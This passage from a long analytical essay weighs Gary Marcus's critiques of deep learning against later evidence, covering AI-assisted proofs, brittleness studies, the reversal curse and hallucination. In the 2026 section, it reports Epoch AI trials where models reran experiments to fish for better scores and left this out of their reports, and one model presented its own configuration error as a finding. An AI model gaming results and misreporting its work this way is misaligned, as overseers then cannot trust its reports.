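7. It doesn't inherently distinguish causes from correlations.
8. It presumes a largely stable world.
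9. It gives good approximations that people often can't fully trust.
10. It is hard to engineer with.

Several of these criticisms still apply, especially the ones about transparency and trust. The second and fourth look much weaker today, because GPT-3 was taking on new tasks two years later and open-ended inference is now a large part of what people use chatbots for. Marcus wanted to combine deep learning with other methods, not abandon it.

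In August 2020, Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published a test of GPT-3 in MIT Technology Review. OpenAI hadn't given them access, so a colleague ran the prompts. Each prompt was a short scenario for GPT-3 to continue, and doing so called for everyday knowledge of objects, bodies or people. In one, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything wrong with it and drinks it. GPT-3 added, "You are now dead."

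Marcus and Davis picked scenarios they expected to cause trouble, and their article showed mainly failures, though they also posted the full list, which includes many successes. Failures on hand-picked questions don't show how often a model fails in general, but they can show that it lacks an ability if anyone with that ability would pass. The grape juice story is a less clear case. GPT-3 was a base model, and in published stories a narrator who sniffs a suspicious drink and swallows it anyway is fairly likely to die, so the continuation was a decent guess about fiction even though it was bad advice about juice.

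The following year, Marcus and Davis objected to the term "foundation model" in an article for The Gradient. They argued that a foundation has to be something people can safely build on, and that these models were too unreliable for that. Bommasani and Liang had chosen the word partly because a foundation is unfinished, which answers the charge that the term is boastful but not the concern about reliability. Developers have since built many products on these models, so if Marcus and Davis expected unreliability to prevent that, they were wrong. But they were right that the models were unreliable, and users of those products still run into confident errors.

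Marcus's most famous article, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", appeared in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out. He argued that the benefits of making models larger might run out, since no law of nature guaranteed them, and that larger models hadn't become correspondingly more truthful. He pointed to a contest at the computer game NetHack in which a program of hand-written rules had beaten the neural networks.

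### Later models and the five-year-old

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that summer that later versions of GPT quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists, according to *Gary Marcus*, a wiki page that collects Alexander's remarks. Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a local five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. He pointed out that five-year-olds are bad at practical reasoning but aren't missing a part of the brain that adults have. A low score may therefore show a weaker version of an ability rather than its absence.

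One child is a small sample, but the comparison exposes a gap in the argument from models' mistakes. Marcus's stronger reply is that a later model's correct answer proves little, because his questions were public and the model could have trained on them. That is a good reason to ignore any particular question, but it doesn't easily explain why models also improved on unpublished ones.

Alexander gave a 97% chance that before 2030 someone would release a deep-learning language model that Marcus would admit was significantly better. Marcus has since described Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the biggest advance in AI since the language model. Whether Alexander has won depends on whether Claude Code is a deep-learning system or, as Marcus thinks, a hybrid.

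Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni answered the 1998 argument more directly. They had earlier shown that neural networks often failed to combine familiar words in new ways, but in 2023 they reported in Nature that an ordinary transformer could learn to do it. They trained it on many short episodes, each with its own invented language. In one, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" to do the previous thing three times, while in the next the words meant something else. Memorising meanings didn't help, so training pushed the network towards inferring each word's meaning from a few examples and applying it to new combinations. The network did this about as systematically as human participants and made some of the same mistakes.

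Lake and Baroni built no rules or variables into that network, but they trained it on thousands of cases of the skill they tested. It still failed when it had to produce sequences longer than those in its training. Marcus could rightly say that they had only enlarged the training space, although the same might be true of the infants, who had seven months of experience before they heard "ga na ga".

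### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is the hardest test of Marcus's view, because a theorem is a rule that holds for every value of its variables, and no number of examples can prove one. In September 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", giving a fluid infinite speed, as Scientific American reported. In October OpenAI released a large collection of other results. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude.

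The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It holds that all of the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line in the complex plane (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). If so, the primes stay as close as possible to their expected distribution. Alpöge published a four-page note but no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of code for Lean, a proof checker.

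Other people confirmed the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they had to establish. The formal statement had to be the right one, and it came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had already vetted it. The code had to compile, and dozens of people reported that it did. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers accepted every step, including two that have been proved unable to accept a false one.

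Understanding the proof is taking longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a 265-page draft that Rubinstein wrote with the help of three AI systems to explain the argument in ordinary mathematical terms. The draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered statements but proves none of them outright, so readers still depend on the Lean code for those.

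### Marcus's reading of the proof

Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued against concluding much from it about AI in general. Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician and guided the work for months. Lean checked the result, and Claude could build on Mathlib, which has over two million lines of formal mathematics written by at least hundreds of people. Few other fields have anything like Lean or Mathlib. Marcus compared the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which amazed everyone but changed little.

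The opposing reading is that a general-purpose language model supplied much of the reasoning for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years. On this reading, the help the model had can't explain the result, because mathematicians already had talent, Lean and Mathlib and hadn't proved the hypothesis with them.

Marcus is right that Claude didn't do it alone, but it isn't clear how much guidance it needed. An earlier result suggests that the amount may vary a lot. In August, an unreleased Claude model raised the best known lower bound in a related problem about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. A person had asked it to attack the hypothesis itself, and Anthropic describes the bound as an unintended by-product. The paper, which lists Claude (2026)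 as its author, credits the argument to the model and says that Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation. Sumner is a software engineer, not a brilliant number theorist. Two mathematicians, including Alpöge, studied the result afterwards.

The comparison with Deep Blue is weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, while people already use Claude, which produced the proof, to write software and essays. Marcus also complained about the length of the proof, which he put at 250,000 pages. Three days later, Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which Rubinstein also checked. At the same number of lines per page, that is about 1,100 pages. The proof is still hard to read, but it no longer looks like brute force on the scale he described.

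His point about checking is much stronger, because checking can make a model reliable on long proofs without making it any better at mathematics. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. If nothing checks the steps, the whole proof will be correct with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. If Lean checks each step and the model tries again whenever one fails, it will need only about 1,010 tries at individual steps to finish the proof.

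Real proofs are harder than this, because most valid steps lead nowhere. Lean can reject a step that doesn't follow, but it can't determine whether a valid step is useful. The proof has no errors because Lean checked it, but in November Alpöge and Claude still had to choose the lemmas and the overall route.

Outsiders can't fully tell how the work is divided, because only the companies have some of the records. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither the procedure behind its October results nor how often it failed. He wrote that the new system might be a real step towards general intelligence or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data. The complaint is fair, because a model that solves one problem in three could produce the same list of theorems as one that solves one in ten thousand, but only the first would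 be much use in a field without a checker.

### Does Lean vindicate the neurosymbolic proposal?

Marcus has long argued for neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, 2025) argues for combining them because networks are good at learning but weak at generalizing, and symbolic systems are the reverse. A language model that writes proofs for the proof checker Lean seems to fit this division of strengths exactly. When the model applies a lemma about every number to the number 7, Lean substitutes 7 by a fixed rule that works the same way for any other number.

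Prominent researchers thought combining neural networks with symbolic tools was the wrong direction. Scientific American quotes Turing Award winner Richard Sutton as saying that adding a more hand-crafted symbolic part "is probably a mistake", and reports that Yann LeCun called such approaches incompatible with the way neural networks learn. If they meant that symbolic tools wouldn't help, they were wrong. Marcus says he welcomes the laboratories' use of such tools and doesn't regard it as a failure on their part.

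The difficulty is that "neurosymbolic" is a broad term. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus applied it to AlphaFold, the protein-structure program. If any network that works with an ordinary program qualifies, so does a chatbot with a calculator, and few people would dispute that this combination is useful. *The Algebraic Mind*, a book about the machinery of the mind, addressed the more ambitious question of how a learning system could itself come to represent variables and apply rules to them. The proof assistant Lean sits outside the network and does not change what the network can represent.

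Evidence about models without a proof checker therefore matters more. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which used the proof checker Lean, and its companion AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Marcus (2024) published *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* days later. At the 2025 Olympiad, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems without Lean, writing proofs in ordinary language that human graders marked. Their training may well have relied on automatic checks, but during the test the models had to keep track of their variables themselves.

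Symbolic tools have worked as Marcus predicted, but neural networks have also done more than he said they could. Results from language models paired with Lean support his advice to engineers, but not his diagnosis of what networks lack. The Olympiad results are evidence against that diagnosis.

Neither result shows that the models understand mathematics as mathematicians do. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), Bessis argues that proving theorems was never the hardest part of mathematics. He describes a theorem of his own that was easy to prove once he had the right definitions, and says the harder part was sensing that something like it ought to be true. Marcus reports in *Two dire warnings* (2026) that the mathematician Terence Tao has made a similar distinction between solving puzzles and finding new insights. Nobody has yet finished a readable account of the Riemann proof, so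 it's too early to say whether it contains new ideas or an enormous combination of old ones.

Judging a system's mathematical ability by its prose can also lead readers to underestimate it. In August Alpöge announced that the six-sphere, a six-dimensional version of the surface of a ball, has a complex structure, which settles another old question. The accompanying paper, nearly 100 pages written with Claude, was "so poorly written" that the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine he expected trouble with it.

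### How the predictions turned out

| Marcus's prediction | Verdict by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The standard networks of the 1990s won't extend copying beyond their training space (1998) | Right |
| Networks that generalize by similarity will state falsehoods (2001) | Right so far |
| Deep learning is nearing or hitting a wall (2018, 2022) | Wrong |
| Language models on their own will stay stuck on abstract rules (2023) | Mostly wrong |
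| Generative AI "will soon flame out" (July 2024) | Wrong |
| Checkable methods will help mathematics more than other fields (2024) | Right so far |
| The future of AI is neurosymbolic (2024) | Undecided |

Marcus would most dispute the verdict on his claim that deep learning was hitting a wall. He could say that he meant the strategy of simply making models larger, and that progress since then has owed a lot to reinforcement learning and tools. That would defend part of the 2022 article well, but the 2018 paper was about deep learning as a whole, which includes transformers trained with reinforcement learning.

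Marcus predicted that the AI industry would "flame out," but more than two years later hundreds of millions of people use its products. He now makes the narrower claim that AI doesn't earn enough to justify the investment, which could still turn out to be true.

Marcus's neurosymbolic prediction will stay undecided while "neurosymbolic" can mean anything from adding a calculator to building a new kind of network. In a fair test, researchers would give the same model hard problems with and without its symbolic tools, in fields where people can judge the answers but no program can. They would also publish the failures.

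## Brittleness: failing when irrelevant details change

Marcus's copying network failed on odd numbers, although they were no harder to copy than even ones. A system is brittle when it fails after a change that would make no difference to someone with the ability in question. To test language models for brittleness, researchers take problems that a model solves, alter an irrelevant detail and measure how far the model's accuracy drops.

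A model is brittle if it fails when an irrelevant detail changes. Suppose a model correctly adds up the apples in a short word problem. If it fails when the apples become pears, it is brittle. Other mistakes have different causes. If the model gets one such problem in twenty wrong whatever the fruit, it is making ordinary errors. If it fails when the numbers grow from two digits to nine, the problem has become harder. If it can't work out how many apples are in a gross because it never learned that a gross is 144, it lacks a fact and would fail with pears too. Brittleness is the most worrying of these for anyone judging competence, because it casts doubt on the answers the model got right.

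The drop also has to be larger than chance would produce. A score of 90% on 100 questions has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4. A fall from 90% to 86% may therefore be due to chance.

### Clever Hans and his successors

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was usually right when the questioner knew the answer and usually wrong when the questioner didn't. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up when the count reached the right number, and Hans stopped when they straightened up. Von Osten wasn't cheating, and Pfungst himself gave the cue even when he tried not to.

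Hans was using a shortcut that people who knew the answers could never have exposed by asking more questions. Pfungst had to create cases in which the cue did not indicate the correct answer.

Tom McCoy and colleagues did the same for language models in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), and named their test HANS. It concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. Models learned the task from a large dataset called MNLI, in which three crude rules of thumb usually give the right answer:

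| Answer "yes" if the second sentence … | Case where this fails | MNLI examples for | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| is an unbroken stretch of the first | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

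The word-overlap rule is right in 89% of the cases where it applies. Even the 261 exceptions may not teach a model much. In 133 of them, only the first sentence contains a negation, so a model could handle those with a second crude rule based on negation.

BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test questions. On HANS, it scored below 20% in each of the three kinds of case where the rule of thumb misleads, where guessing would score 50%. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to the training data, most of the failures disappeared, so BERT could learn the distinction but had not needed it for MNLI.

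In a follow-up, McCoy and two colleagues trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only random details such as the order of the training examples. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on swapped sentences, such as whether "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". A model that had learned something about word order could therefore get nearly the same standard score as one that ignored it.

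Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found an even simpler shortcut. Their test gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible assumptions, and asks which assumption makes the reason support the claim. For example, "People can choose not to use Google" supports "Google is not a harmful monopoly" only if other search engines don't redirect to Google. BERT scored 77%, three points below untrained people. But it still scored about 71% when it saw only the two assumptions, which should have made the task impossible. Words such as "not" were more common in the correct assumptions. Niven and Kao then added a copy of each example with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that every cue appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. On this version of the test, all the models scored no better than chance.

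These results don't carry over to current chatbots, because BERT had learned the quirks of one dataset and then answered questions from it. By 2022, GPT-3, which saw only a few examples in its prompt, lost much less accuracy than models trained this way when tested on HANS instead of MNLI. Developers no longer use either test to measure their best models.

Contamination, where the test questions or close copies of them were in the training data, is now a bigger threat to benchmarks. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) points to signs of this on the AIME, an American mathematics exam for school students. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests it was easier, but models did worse. The models may have trained on the 2024 questions.

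### Unlikely answers

HANS exposed quirks of one dataset. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and other colleagues looked for a weakness that comes from next-word prediction itself. They argued that a system trained to produce probable text will do worse when the correct answer is improbable, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant.

In one test, GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one.

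Bayes' rule gives one way to understand this. The probability of an answer, given the coded text, is

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{code})\propto P(\text{code}\mid\text{answer})\,P(\text{answer})$$

For a perfect decoder, the coded letters rule out every sentence but one, so it doesn't matter how probable that sentence is as English. But GPT-4 was an imperfect decoder. Suppose its reading of the letters favours the correct sentence over a more natural one by ten to one, but the natural sentence is a hundred times more probable as English. Overall, the natural sentence is then ten times more probable, and the user gets a fluent but incorrect message.

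Performance also dropped on rare versions of a task. GPT-4 did better on shift ciphers with a shift of 13, which people often use online to hide spoilers, than on those with less common shifts, although the procedure is the same.

Having a model write out its steps helps, but its accuracy still depends on how probable the correct answer is. In a 2024 study by Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, GPT-4 worked through ciphers step by step, and its accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on the answer's probability. McCoy and colleagues then tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also used more tokens when the answer was improbable. It improved most on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word.

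People would show some of this effect as well. Someone who decodes "the cat sat on the met" will notice the slip and fix it, but nobody can do that with a string of unrelated words. Still, a careful person with a pencil would get most of the unrelated words right, and GPT-4 didn't. A model with tools can easily avoid the effect by writing a short program that shifts letters regardless of what they spell.

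### Facts that work in one direction

The reversal curse is a more extreme case, because the altered question asks for the same fact. Berglund and colleagues invented facts, such as that a woman named Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time", so that no model could have been trained on them before. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these statements and then asked about them in both directions. After training on sentences that put the description first, the model gave the right name 97% of the time when the question also began with the description. When the question began with the name and asked for the description, accuracy was close to zero, and the correct answer was no more probable than a random one.

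The effect also appears in a milder form with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. She appears online mostly in articles about him, so the training data contain far more text in which his name comes before hers than the reverse.

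The direction of prediction seems to be part of the cause. LLaDA, a 2025 language model, learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. Its developers gave models a line from a well-known Chinese poem and asked for the line after or before it. GPT-4o got 83% of the following lines but only 34% of the preceding ones. LLaDA did nearly as well on preceding lines as on following ones. It got fewer of the following lines than GPT-4o, but more of the preceding ones.

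Many people who know a poem by heart would also struggle to recall the line before a given one, so the poem test is weak evidence of a difference between models and people. The Barrington test is much stronger evidence, because anyone who remembers who directed the film can answer the question in either direction.

Current systems can get around this problem in several ways. Famous facts appear on the web in both orders, a search can find the rest, and a reasoning model can list candidates and check each one in the direction it learned. These workarounds help less when a company fine-tunes a model on its own documents and expects it to answer any question about them. If the documents only list which machine each part fits, the model may not be able to list the parts that fit a given machine.

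### Five small kiwis

The best-known test of whether irrelevant details affect a model's answers, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), uses arithmetic that a ten-year-old can do. Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, and turned them into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same test.

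Scores varied between versions, and most models did worse on average than on the original questions. But the best models hardly changed, and GPT-4o scored about 95% on both the original and the altered questions. Many of the smaller drops could have been due to chance. New numbers can also make a sum harder, since 38 + 47 takes more work than 30 + 40.

A variant called GSM-NoOp produced much larger drops in accuracy. It adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o fell from 95% to 63%, o1-preview from 95% to 77%, and one small model lost about 65 points. Showing a model eight worked versions of the same question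 beforehand made little difference.

A pupil who subtracted the five small kiwis because of their size would be following a habit about word problems instead of thinking about kiwis, which is what the test was designed to detect. A defender of the models could say that the questions are misleading, since school problems rarely mention a number for no reason and a pupil may assume that the teacher wants the small kiwis left out. That might excuse some of the errors, but it's a poor excuse for subtracting fruit because of its size.

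Reasoning models are less easily distracted, but irrelevant details can still cause them to make mistakes. In 2025 Rajeev and colleagues added unrelated sentences to mathematics problems, including the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. These sentences at least tripled the rate of wrong answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The original rate was very low, and the researchers had searched for sentences that would cause errors, so the result is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary user would see.

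The best models of 2026 work on much harder problems. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. This score doesn't directly measure whether irrelevant details distract the model. But a coding agent has to read thousands of lines unrelated to the bug it is fixing, and an agent that used every number it read would be unlikely to succeed.

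### The Tower of Hanoi

Apple's other well-known study caused a bigger argument. Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles because they could adjust the size of each one without changing its rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

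The researchers ran each model 25 times on each size of puzzle, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models. Ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models on easy puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write fewer intermediate steps, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

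By the definition of brittleness, the number of disks is a poor choice of irrelevant detail. To move $n$ disks, the player has to move the top $n-1$ out of the way, move the largest, and then move the other $n-1$ back on top of it. If $M(n)$ is the number of moves, then

$$M(n)=2M(n-1)+1,\qquad M(1)=1,\qquad\text{so}\quad M(n)=2^n-1$$

Ten disks take $2^{10}-1=1{,}023$ moves, and fifteen take $2^{15}-1=32{,}767$. The models had to write out every move. If each one takes about ten tokens, the output grows as follows:

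| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | about 2,600 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,000 |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 41,000 |
| 13 | 8,191 | about 82,000 |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 330,000 |

A model limited to 64,000 tokens can't write out the solution for thirteen or more disks, however well it understands the puzzle, so its failure there isn't evidence about its ability to reason. But the models began to fail at around eight disks, where the list of moves takes up a small fraction of the limit.

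Rare slips could explain much of this. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will solve the puzzle in 77% of attempts with eight disks, in 36% with ten, and almost never with fifteen. This looks like a sudden loss of ability, even though the model is equally good at every move. But a constant error rate doesn't fit all of the data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 with ten, so something other than the number of moves required had changed.

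*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short reply that Alex Lawsen wrote with the model Claude Opus, reports preliminary tests in which several models were asked instead to write a program that prints the solution to the fifteen-disk puzzle. They did so with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens. The models could therefore state the procedure, but they may have recalled it rather than worked it out, since the program is a standard exercise in programming courses. Along with Apple's finding that supplying a procedure didn't help, this suggests that the models had the method but couldn't reliably carry out the steps themselves.

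Small models can fail at the Tower of Hanoi in a way that looks like success. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt by Qwen3-4B at the puzzle with seven disks, which needs 127 moves. The model made an illegal move at step 23 but kept going. After 63 steps, the number needed for six disks, its output stated that all the disks had reached the right peg.

The River Crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet Apple's original paper counted failures on such cases against the models. The revised version stops at five pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the experiment with only solvable puzzles and found that models could handle more than 100 pairs. It also found that they still went wrong at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, even when allowed to solve it a few moves at a time.

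The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because a puzzle that large needs a boat for at least four people, and two pairs can then cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly, until everyone is across. Three pairs with a boat for two is a harder puzzle, although its solution has only 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at it, usually by about the fourth move, while it solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web, but that explanation is doubtful for three pairs, since versions of that puzzle have circulated since about the year 800. Whatever caused this failure, it was not output limits or an impossible question, so it is the best evidence in the study that the models' reasoning was unreliable.

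The title *The Illusion of Thinking* claimed more than that. Within weeks, language models had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contrast that Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls "intellectual whiplash". In November 2025, researchers at Cognizant used a small OpenAI model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Their system asked the model for one move at a time and took repeated votes on each, which removed its mistakes without making the model itself better at the puzzle.

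### Uneven performance in 2026

Critics' strongest evidence used to come from tests of completely unfamiliar problems. One such test, ARC-AGI-3, gives a system a series of small games without instructions, so it must work out the rules and the goal by playing. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models succeed only on problems close to their training examples.

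The remaining weaknesses of foundation models are harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor at the Wharton School, calls Anthropic's latest model "jagged", meaning that it is expert at some tasks and well below human level at others. He adds that this unevenness no longer consists of simple errors. Like brittleness, it makes it hard to infer one ability from another. But being better at mathematics than at graphic design isn't brittleness, because the two tasks differ in relevant ways.

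To test this unevenness in research, the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a post-training method, giving each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers compared the results with a human-designed method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and seems to have done so by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

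Both models wrote reports that suggested otherwise. They had rerun nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described these runs in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report didn't mention them at all. Newer models whose training data probably included the paper did better but still couldn't match its results, so having the idea was only part of the difficulty.

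Epoch AI also gave models its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. A person who handed in such work would have had to redo it, so meeting 65% of the requirements did not amount to doing 65% of the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Shojaee and colleagues had faced a similar question about their own token limit.

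Newer models also fell short. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for an employee. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so even the best benchmark scores did not guarantee acceptable work.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked results and open-ended tasks. In their own trials, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that agents wrote on open research questions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most evidence of progress towards automated research comes from narrow tasks that are checked automatically.

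There is good reason to expect such a gap, because developers can give a model millions of automatically marked attempts at mathematics and code but can't do the same for judging whether a research question is worth asking. Part of the gap may also come from the grading, since automatic marking accepts any code that passes the tests, while Epoch's staff marked the models' work as strictly as they would a colleague's.

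Epoch's research experiment doesn't fit neatly into either group, because the models failed even though a program could score the new training method. Each check required training a model, which was slow and expensive, while Lean can check a step of a proof in seconds. The time and money needed for each new attempt may matter as much as whether the result can be verified.

The gap could also close quickly. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch's staff now leave much of that work to the model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Models already score close to the maximum on the tests that are easiest to mark.

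### People fail these tests too

People are often strongly affected by changes that should make no difference. In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and participants must decide which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel always has an even number on the back. The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Very few people get this right.

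In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students the same problem, reworded to be about drinking. The cards showed "beer", "Coke" and two ages, and the rule was that beer drinkers had to be over 19. Nearly three quarters of the students correctly chose the "beer" card and the card showing an age that was too young. None of the students solved the version with letters and numbers.

Students who fail with letters are brittle by the definition used for models, but we don't conclude that they can't reason. They can reason with this kind of rule in some settings and not in others. Similarly, a drop in a model's score on an altered test supports the conclusion that its ability is narrower than the original score suggested. Most of these studies didn't measure how far people's scores drop on the same questions, so they don't show whether the model is worse than people.

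The particular mistakes can be more informative than the size of the drop. Someone who adds up Oliver's kiwis carelessly might get almost any number, but someone who subtracts whatever number follows "but" will get exactly 185. BERT's errors on HANS also fit a shortcut, because it answered "yes" where the rules of thumb lead to "yes". When the wrong answers are the ones a shortcut would produce, the shortcut is a much better explanation than bad luck or a hard question.

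Passing an altered test can be misleading for the same reason. A developer could train a model on thousands of word problems with irrelevant clauses until it always answered 190 to the kiwi problem. The model might have learned to reason about the fruit, or only to ignore any number that comes after "but". A tester could check by changing the ending so that Oliver eats five of the kiwis and the question asks how many are left, which makes the correct answer 185.

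## What hallucination is and why models do it

A model that hallucinates can make up an answer to a simple question, even without the change to an irrelevant detail that causes a brittle model to fail. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

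### Kinds of hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible statement that a model presents as true but that is false or unsupported by a given source. For example, if a user asks for a summary of an article on the Sydney Harbour Bridge, which opened in 1932, a summary that gives a different opening year contains a hallucination.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Contradicts the prompt | The article gives the year as 1932, but the summary gives 1923 |
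| Unsupported by the source | The summary adds that the bridge has a steel arch, which the article never mentions |
| Contradicts the world | Without any article, the model answers that the bridge opened in 1930 |

When the task is to stick to a source, a true statement can count as a hallucination. For example, a summary might correctly say that a bridge has a steel arch when the source doesn't mention one. Researchers call hallucinations that contradict the source "intrinsic" and the rest "extrinsic", but they disagree about what "extrinsic" covers. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use it for statements that the input can't verify, which includes the steel arch. Kalai and colleagues use it for statements that contradict the training data or the outside world, which excludes the arch. Two studies can therefore report different hallucination rates for the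 same summaries.

Hallucinating differs from lying. On the usual definition, liars say what they believe to be false and want their listeners to believe it. A model with no information about Kalai's birthday has no true belief about the date to conceal.

"Error" is a broader term than "hallucination". It includes misspellings, which nobody would mistake for facts, and arguably outdated information. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Bowen Xu, 2025) gives the example of someone who learned that the capital of China is Chang'an, which was once true. A popular myth that a model picked up from its training data is a borderline case, because it is a plausible falsehood but the training data support it.

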